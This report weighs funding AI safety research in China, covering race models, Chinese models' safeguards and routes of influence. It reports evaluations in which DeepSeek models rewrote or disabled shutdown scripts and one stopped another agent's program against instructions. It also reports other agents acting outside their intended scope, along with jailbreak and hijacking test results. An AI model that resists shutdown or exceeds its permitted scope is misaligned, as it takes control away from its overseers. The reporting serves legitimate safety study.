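If k is 1 and S is 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. If outsiders double the safety work to 4, the laboratory triples its capability to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47 per cent, even though the laboratory has acted sensibly by its own standards. If a lack of chips or money had kept its capability at 1, the same safety work would have raised the chance of survival to 78 per cent.

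Compensation is therefore most dangerous when developers are holding back a lot because they fear an accident. The post's guess was that developers were not holding back much yet but might later. Anthropic has since limited its release of Mythos, which is some restraint that better safety methods could loosen. Chinese developers may be closer to the case with a fixed limit, because US export controls restrict their chips. A company that already trains the largest model its chips allow cannot respond to a safer method by training a larger one, though it could still release its models with less testing.

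### The example with a faster race

Risk compensation is easy to add to the worked example. Treat the Chinese risk as the hazard of each step in AI development multiplied by the pace, meaning the number of steps that developers take in the period. A grant lowers the hazard per step by 20 per cent. If developers then speed up by 25 per cent, the result is

0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00,

and the Chinese risk is back at 10 per cent. A speed-up of 10 per cent would leave most of the benefit, with a Chinese risk of 8.8 per cent and a total of 13.4 per cent. A speed-up of 40 per cent would push the Chinese risk to 11.2 per cent and the total to 15.6 per cent, which is worse than if the funder had done nothing.

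*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of each step up in capability from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month. A developer that moves faster takes more steps in a given year, but it needs the same number to reach a given level of capability, and the period of exposure is shorter. Moving faster does harm because researchers have less time to learn how to make the next model safe. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

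Gan's model also suggests that pace may matter more than safety spending. With three laboratories racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Making every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common rule that slows all of them lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The starting figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. But if the comparison is even roughly right, a funder should value research that helps rivals verify each other's restraint, as well as research that makes each model safer.

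The kind of safety work also matters because it can affect whether developers race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI without danger up to a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Beyond it, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms always race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high. Work that only reduces the risk of going beyond the threshold can therefore lead them to race. Work that raises the threshold faster encourages restraint, because it shortens the wait for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

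### How large the effect is likely to be

Evidence for risk compensation outside AI is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR racing, where driving a little faster can win the race, but many studies in other fields found little or no effect. According to the post, compensation is probably partial in most cases, in part because people take time to adjust and are safer until they do. Frontier AI resembles motor racing more than ordinary driving, since a small lead can be worth a lot.

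An experiment gives some reason to doubt that developers would respond to safety as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, under three different levels of maximum risk. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, a safer method will not lead them to take much more risk unless it also changes their place in the race. Chinese developers, who are behind, may also be more likely to choose unsafe development.

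Helping Chinese developers catch up would not necessarily ease competitive pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. At full enmity, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the safety level from 40 to 20 per cent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also finds that subsidies which bring rivals closer together encourage them to cut corners, at least when safety greatly reduces performance. A safety grant that also helped Chinese developers build more capable systems could do harm in this way.

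Another race model gives a reason to help with safety alone. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions matter. Another version also counts the loser's precautions, as would be appropriate if both states ran risky tests along the way. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival may enjoy part of the benefit, so both become less careful. When the states are bitter enemies and know nothing about their capabilities, giving the winner's and loser's precautions equal weight can halve each state's safety effort.

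Emery-Xu and colleagues add that when one side invests less in safety, the other side gains less from its own precautions. Those precautions do little good if a failure on the first side would harm both anyway. By the same logic, better precautions in China would give American developers more reason to take their own. The worked example leaves out this benefit, which would work against risk compensation.

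Developers can also respond to outside funding by spending less on safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its technology. In the model, the firms invest less in safety when the provider invests more, although total investment does not fall. Similarly, a Chinese developer that could rely on a foreign-funded group for safety testing might see less need for its own team. The grant would then add less to overall safety work than it appeared to, even if the group spent every dollar on new work.

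### What a published paper leaves behind

The second objection is that if anyone can copy a finding, work published in California already reaches Beijing for free. Chinese researchers' slides at the Tsinghua launch carried Western logos, which suggests that it does. The last row of the table shows how much this could reduce the total risk. If a Western method cuts the Western risk by a fifth and works only half as well in China, the total falls to 12.6 per cent, the same as with a project that cuts only the Chinese risk by a fifth.

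A group in China that only writes papers could still deserve a grant if it leads the world on some problem or produces equally good work for less money. But those reasons would apply just as well to a team in Toronto or Seoul. A case for funding China in particular has to rest on benefits that can't be shared by publishing a paper.

Publishing a safety technique does not ensure that developers will adopt it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that they are more likely to do so if the technique is easy to implement and reduces capability only slightly. Techniques that slow developers down may spread unevenly. The forum post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that, without regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt such techniques and lose time while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The post assumes that safety techniques slow developers down, and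 it concludes that donors should spend more on policy. Its argument does show how a published method might help only the developers that needed it least. The case for funding safety researchers in China therefore depends heavily on whether they can persuade companies there to use such methods.

Tacit skill, the kind people learn by doing, is hard to learn from published research. A paper on interpretability describes the experiment that worked, but seldom the twenty that failed or how the researchers could tell that a promising result was an error in their code. A newcomer learns these things fastest by working beside someone who knows them. This is a reason to fund people and their training more than papers, but not always a reason to spend the money in China, since a Chinese doctoral student can learn the same skills in London and take them home.

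Testing in Chinese is another candidate. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. Chinese is not rare in the training data of Chinese models, but a safeguard developed and tested in English may behave differently in Chinese. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI models in 16 languages, reports that the effect of a safety measure can reverse from one language to another. Safeguards therefore need testing in Chinese by people who know the slang and euphemisms that malicious users would use. However, Chinese speakers live all over the world and anyone can download an open-weight model, so a team in Singapore could do much of this work.

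Access is harder to get from abroad. Open weights let outsiders study a model only after its release, when a warning may come too late. Before then, only the developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies also have stronger systems than the ones they release. A foreign foundation is unlikely to see any of this. A researcher in Beijing whose former students work at the company might, although a grant could pay only for the researcher's time and could not secure the company's consent.

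Trust is the hardest benefit of safety research to transfer between countries. An engineer at a Chinese company may discount a warning from an American organisation, especially one that supports limits on chip sales to China, but listen to the same warning from a former professor. Officials who may one day have to judge whether a foreign test result was reported honestly will want advice from people they know. Trust between rivals can also lower risk directly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity always means less danger, and they suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and sharing discoveries.

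Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A foundation cannot offer such a deal, because it does not control what either country builds. Its grants would help China whether or not Beijing showed any restraint, so an American official who hoped to trade technical help for restraint could reasonably object that the foundation was giving that help away.

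## How researchers in China could influence Chinese developers

Supporters of funding safety researchers in China hope that a few well-placed researchers might affect systems used all over the world, because a handful of companies train nearly all the leading Chinese models. This can work only if Chinese safeguards have room to improve and the companies are willing to listen.

### How well the safeguards work

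The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the widely repeated figure that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when they run on a DeepSeek model than on a leading American one. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published the test in September 2025. The test covered hijacking, which CAISI describes as a third party hiding instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent will read, to make it leak the user's data or run harmful code.

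CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Three of the American models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The 12-fold figure is for R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models. The gap was about as wide for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. GovConExec reports that DeepSeek's models responded to 94 per cent of malicious jailbreak prompts and the American models to 8 per cent.

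Those models are now more than a year old, and at least one newer Chinese model seems to do better. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 would still help develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

Other recent Chinese models refuse direct harmful requests but comply under attack. Testers at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported in May that the model refused every direct request, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful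 requests but with up to 99.4 per cent under attack, according to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026).

Some American models are vulnerable to jailbreaks too. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports July 2026 estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If that also holds for Chinese models, their developers need engineers who will install known defences more than new research.

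A broader test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), found the August version of the model substantially safer than the April version. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most of all for biological risks.

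In the same assessment's evidence on loss of control, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid shutdown in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations on a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when testers had told it to allow shutdown. It also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Both groups cautioned that the models often appeared to detect that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

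Weak safeguards do less harm in a less capable model. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. One benchmark in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can build a complete exploit when given a vulnerability. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But if Chinese models stay only months behind, they will soon have the abilities that American models had in July, and safeguards like K3.1 Pro's would do little to keep attackers from using them.

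### Whether the models are getting safer

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor can show trends because it repeats its tests as new models appear. Its risk index accounts for both dangerous capability and safety, so the index can rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards stay the same.

The monitor's first report covered 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index rose over the previous year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Among Chinese developers, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell for all the misuse risks, while the biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's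 Claude models stayed low throughout.

In May 2026, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitor in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices rose far more than in the year before, and changes to the monitor may account for some of the increase.

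The finding from May is more useful to a funder. Developers seem to be making progress against misuse, so outside help might add more on loss of control. However, developers may not much want to hear about a risk on which they have made little progress.

### How open weights spread the effect

People outside China use these models heavily. In the week after its release on 17 October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, an international platform for comparing and using AI models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write. DeepSeek can change the protections on its own service at any time, but it can't change them on copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

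Anyone who downloads V4 Pro can run it without the guardrails that add 18 to 47 points. CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak written for DeepSeek's V3.2 and shared on social media worked unchanged on V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had fixed that flaw before releasing V4 Pro, every copy would have included the fix.

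Researchers therefore have the most influence before release, and over what goes into the model. Tencent left material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data for its Hy4 model, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). A user cannot remove this protection as easily as they can switch off a filter, although someone with the right data could train the missing skills back in. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and planned to release the weights and system cards (documents describing a model and its tests) in the following days. A researcher who first saw the model then would have been too late to influence its training data.

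### Routes from researcher to developer

Hiring is the most direct route. A company that hires a safety researcher gains practical skill that papers leave out, and the researcher may be able to change the training data or the tests a model has to pass. University ties, such as Z.ai's with Tsinghua, help with hiring. The route fails if the company moves the researcher to other work or ignores the safety team when a launch is near. Alvin Wang Graylin visited Chinese laboratories and officials around the World AI Conference in July 2026 and found that frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of its own (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A specialist in loss of control might therefore spend their time checking models against content rules.

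In joint testing, researchers provide the test methods and the developer provides access and sometimes money. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test Hy4 before its release. Testing before release can reveal a flaw while the company still has time to retrain the model or delay the launch.

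Joint testing also has weaknesses. Concordia AI could only send V4 Pro requests and read the answers, so it could not examine the model's training or internal workings. It published its report in late November, about three months after the August version, which was too late for anyone who had already downloaded the model. A tester that depends on fees also has a reason not to upset the next client, although Concordia AI did publish the unflattering shutdown results. Because DeepSeek paid for this test, a grant for the same work would have added little. Grants matter more for tests that no developer will pay for. Fangcun AI took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek for its October evaluation, so the funding had to come from elsewhere.

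Standards committees are slower but reach more companies at once. Experts can propose definitions, thresholds and test methods to bodies such as TC260, which sets national cybersecurity standards, or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. If a proposed test becomes part of a standard, companies may add it to their release checks because a regulator or large customer expects it. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance works on evaluation standards and on "maturity models", which grade how developed a company's safety practices are. But a committee can weaken a proposal until every company already meets it, and a company can pass the required test without fixing the underlying problem.

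Public scores need the least cooperation from developers, because a tester can often use the same access as any customer. A bad score can embarrass a company or cost it business. Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Graylin, which gives foreign customers some influence over them. Scores may also affect disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, reports that Z.ai had shared more about its risk assessments since the previous edition. However, DeepSeek's next model was still vulnerable to the V3.2 jailbreak, even though the jailbreak was public knowledge. A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer.

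Researchers could have the widest effect by advising regulators, because a rule would bind every developer. Chinese authorities can act quickly once they decide that a product is harmful, as they have with chatbots designed to create emotional dependency. According to Graylin, however, their main concern is still politically sensitive content. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, so expert concerns may be reaching officials. Someone would also have to check that companies comply with any rule. Paul Triolo, writing alongside Graylin, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, but sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to companies' models before release.

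A company may also agree with the researchers but lack the means to act. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a company short of chips may well cut safety testing before it cuts training.

Some invented numbers show how much the last step matters. Suppose a testing project costs $200,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. Half the time the developer would have found the flaw anyway, and it fixes only a quarter of the flaws that outsiders report. The chance that the project leads to a fix that would not otherwise have happened is

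0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 6.25%,

so each extra fix costs $3.2 million on average. If the company trusts the tester enough to fix half of the reported flaws instead, the cost falls to $1.6 million. That is as large a saving as doing the same research for half the money.

### What companies have changed, and why

Chinese researchers have produced rules that a developer could adopt. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework for managing frontier risks. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger protections and controlled deployment, and "red lines", at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then applied the framework to recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and found that none had crossed a red line. The laboratory trains models itself, so a developer has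 already used the framework, though one that helped to write it. The framework would face a harder test if a commercial developer's model crossed a red line just before launch.

Chinese AI companies have made safety promises, but evidence that they have kept them is harder to find. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which included testing their models for risks and being open about what the models can do. The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

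Many of those releases came before the commitments, and the companies may have run tests without publishing them, so the count cannot show how many signatories broke their word. It does suggest that the promise of openness had little effect. A written policy at a Chinese company would also not necessarily be the work of Chinese researchers, because the company could have copied one of many existing examples. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of AI companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

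The changes of 2026 are more concrete. DeepSeek is the best example of possible outside influence. FAR.AI published its attack results in May, DeepSeek released the much safer version of V4 Pro in August, and it then paid for an outside test that it could not veto. Criticism may have prompted these changes, but the timing fits equally well with a company that improves each version anyway and wants to reassure foreign customers. DeepSeek did not answer the South China Morning Post's questions about the test. It has also worked on reducing reward hacking, but it has a commercial reason to do so because a model that cheats on its tasks is of little use to customers.

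In October, Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its newest model. Kimi K3 had earlier acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation, so testers may have helped alert the company. But AI-driven cyberattacks were also in the news, and Reuters discusses Moonshot's decision and Tencent's data filtering in the context of those attacks. FAR.AI's November results for K3.1 Pro suggest that the limits did not make Moonshot's safeguards robust.

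Tencent had its own reasons to be careful. A month before it launched Hy4, it disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had unexpectedly looked for information in Amap, a mapping service owned by its rival Alibaba, while browsing the web, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised to control its agents' internet access more closely. According to Graylin, it is also lobbying against US restrictions that it considers unjustified. A reputation for caution would help with that lobbying. Alice and Fangcun AI checked Hy4, but Tencent itself appears to have decided to filter the model's training data.

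Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in the late summer of 2026. A staged release gives testers time to find flaws before everyone has the model, and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 could have encouraged Z.ai to choose one. Government pressure is a strong rival explanation. Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, and if Z.ai expected them, it had another reason to go slowly. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had also set an example.

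ByteDance's new safety department is the hardest case to judge. It could employ researchers trained with Western funding, or it could mostly handle compliance. Having the power to delay a launch and hiring people to work on loss of control would be signs that it does more than compliance.

It is not clear that any of these companies acted because outside researchers asked it to. Several causes contributed, and companies rarely explain such decisions publicly. Better evidence would be dated records showing that a tester privately reported a specific flaw, the company acknowledged it, and a repeat test of the next version no longer found it. A funder could ask the researchers it supports to keep such records, with the companies' consent.

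### Access without independent pressure

Sceptics doubt that experts in China can get a company to change if it does not already want to. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, points out that courts, journalists, campaign groups and local communities put pressure on AI companies in the United States. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that experts in China may offer advice within limits that the state sets, but do not form independent centres of pressure. If a company ignores them, they have no one else to appeal to.

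Wang gives the example of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Criticising state surveillance is far more dangerous than criticising the robustness of a company's chatbot, but the case shows that a post at a leading university gives little protection to someone whose criticism officials do not want to hear. Company founders face similar limits. Wang notes that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. Founders who saw this happen will give more weight to what officials want than to what professors advise.

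The reply is that influence in China depends more on access than on public pressure, and that a small expert community can have a lot of access. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Triolo saw researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua in the same technical workshops and policy discussions as standards bodies and major developers. A leading safety researcher joked there that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Concordia AI's Brian Tse advises the conference and sits on the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee. People with this access can take a proposal to the officials and engineers who could act on it, without a public campaign.

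Wang's own account partly supports this reply. If the state decides what companies must do, a few advisers who persuade the right officials could achieve more than a large movement lobbying companies one at a time. But advisers' access depends on officials' goodwill, and to keep it they may soften their criticism or avoid subjects that officials dislike. Western evaluators have this problem too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found external reviews of AI companies in general to be "far from independent".

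Access also gives researchers more influence over some risks than others. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little traction in China, but sees better prospects for joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Companies already have their own reasons to worry about misuse, so they are somewhat receptive to work on it, and a grant there may add less. A grant could add the most on loss of control, where progress has stalled, but that is also where researchers have the least to offer that a company or regulator already wants. That may be changing. Four months after Graylin found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, DeepSeek was paying Concordia AI for a test that covered it.

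## How safety research could strengthen Chinese AI capabilities

A safety researcher whom a Chinese developer trusts can also help it build stronger models, sometimes without meaning to. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes three ways safety work can turn into capability work. The commentary discusses contact between American and Chinese officials and experts, not grants, but the same could happen to foundation-funded research.

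Some safety methods are inherently dual-use. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. RLHF can teach a model to refuse to give a bomb recipe, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions and write the sort of answer people like, which is much of what customers pay for. It can also instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Chinese developers already use RLHF, so more research on the basic method would give them little, but a cheaper or more reliable version would improve both their products and their safeguards.

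Developers can use safety tests to train models in the abilities the tests measure. To measure whether a model can break into a computer network, researchers need realistic networks, a set of tasks and an automatic way to score each attempt. A developer can train a model with the same materials by letting it try the tasks thousands of times and rewarding successful attempts. Researchers can keep the tasks private to prevent this, but then nobody outside the project can check their results.

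Insights from safety research can also speed up later capability work. Interpretability researchers mostly want to show that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, according to RAND, their discoveries inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made the systems more efficient. For example, if a researcher finds that a component requiring a lot of computing power mostly copies words from earlier in the text, an engineer who reads the paper may realise that a component requiring less could do the same job. The new system would be no safer, but it would need fewer chips, which would help Chinese developers because US export controls limit their supply. Nobody can reliably predict such a discovery from a grant proposal, so screening would often miss it.

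RAND therefore prefers exchanges on less technical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks, red lines and incident reporting. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it.

RAND's main concern is that American knowledge will reach China. A grant provides money, but it transfers knowledge only if it comes with visits, joint projects or training.

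### Which areas carry the most risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of safety work against four risks of cooperation: advancing the global frontier of AI capabilities, helping a rival more than one's own side, exposing other sensitive information, and giving someone an opening for deliberate harm. The 22 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, rated the areas as follows.

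| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

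Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They carry little risk of strengthening Chinese capabilities because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Confirming a claim does not improve the system, but designing a device that monitors chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a partner could hide a backdoor in the device to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

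Evaluations are riskier because a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so are useful to anyone. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber risks may also require specialist knowledge that governments prefer to keep secret. A partner could divert shared infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters, from safety experiments to other uses, but partners who share a cluster have a better chance of noticing what the others are doing with it.

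Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but do not rule out cooperation in the other two. Their ratings are based on expert judgement and do not cover interpretability or alignment training, which Chinese university groups work on and which appear in two of RAND's three pathways.

A funder would rank the areas a little differently from a government. Foundations have no secret chip designs to expose, so that risk matters less to them unless the grant pays for joint work with a Western laboratory. Computing access matters more to them because chips provided for safety experiments can also train commercial models, whereas a verification specialist's salary pays mostly for verification work.

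### Whether safety scores measure safety

Researchers can also present capability work as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) warns that they have a motive to do this when they apply for grants. A foreign funder who reads proposals in translation and knows few of the applicants is probably easier to mislead than a Berkeley funder assessing local proposals.

Ren and colleagues looked for the problem in the benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores formed a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of columns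 along which the models differed most. With PC₁ standing for those weights, the capability score of model i is

(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 100 per cent for identical rankings, zero for unrelated ones and −100 per cent for opposite ones. They counted anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average.

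| What a higher score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Holds conversations that people would like | 78.7% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
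| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A laboratory could raise those scores by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety.

The correlations compare different models, not the same model before and after researchers apply a safety method, so a high correlation does not prove that work on a safety property makes models more capable. It does suggest that the property will improve anyway as models advance, in which case a grant to improve it adds little. In 2024, jailbreak resistance and the removal of dangerous knowledge looked like better uses of the money, because more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and had much more dangerous knowledge.

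The models in that study are now long out of date, and later results are more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, for detecting unsafe content or for bias often did not, and some pairs of tests on the same subject had correlations near or below zero. The tests may still be sound, since "refusal" could cover several different things, but a good score on one is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

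*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. On one benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored higher than five of 21 models that could tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. After an adjustment for general knowledge, none of the three safety scores had a detectable link with success at ordinary agent tasks. This is mild evidence against the fear that safer agents are automatically more useful, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

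A funder therefore cannot tell whether a proposal would strengthen capabilities from the name of the benchmark it promises to improve. The funder could ask grantees to test a model's capabilities before and after applying their method, which is cheap and would reveal at least the direct gains.

### How much a grant could add

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is listed in Hong Kong and spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to Longport. That is about $460 million at the exchange rate in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The hypothetical $500,000 grant from the discussion of additionality would be 0.11 per cent of this sum, enough to cover nine and a half hours of Z.ai's research and development. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports spending of 2.13 billion yuan for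 the half-year, a third more than in the same period of 2025. At that rate, the grant would cover about seven hours. MiniMax, another listed developer, spent $253 million in 2025, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*, and the grant would be 0.2 per cent of that.

Even if a developer could spend an entire grant on making its models more capable, the money would add little to its research budget. A $5 million programme would equal only about 1 per cent of Z.ai's research spending in 2025.

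But ideas can be worth far more than they cost. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt costs almost nothing. To allow for this, suppose that a $500,000 interpretability project has a 1 per cent chance of finding a trick that saves ten developers of Z.ai's size 5 per cent of their research spending, and that someone else would have found the trick six months later. Together the ten spend $4.6 billion a year, so the expected saving is

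0.01 × 0.05 × $4.6 billion × 0.5 = $1.15 million.

The developers would gain more than twice what the funder spent, but that gain is only 0.025 per cent of their yearly spending. A hundred such projects would be worth 2.5 per cent, so a funder planning a programme on that scale should take the risk more seriously. If the researchers publish, American developers can use the technique too, and the gap between the two countries may not change.

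The six months could still matter. RAND concedes that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but says a lead of a few months could be very important if AI progress speeds up.

Grants can also slow capability work. If a machine learning graduate takes a funded safety job instead of an engineering job at Alibaba, Alibaba loses an engineer for as long as the funding lasts. The effect reverses if Alibaba later hires the same person, with three years of training that the funder paid for. Anyone who hopes that safety researchers will influence developers from inside wants developers to hire them.

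### How else know-how reaches China

Open publication helps Chinese developers far more than safety grants are likely to. Chinese and American researchers also write papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

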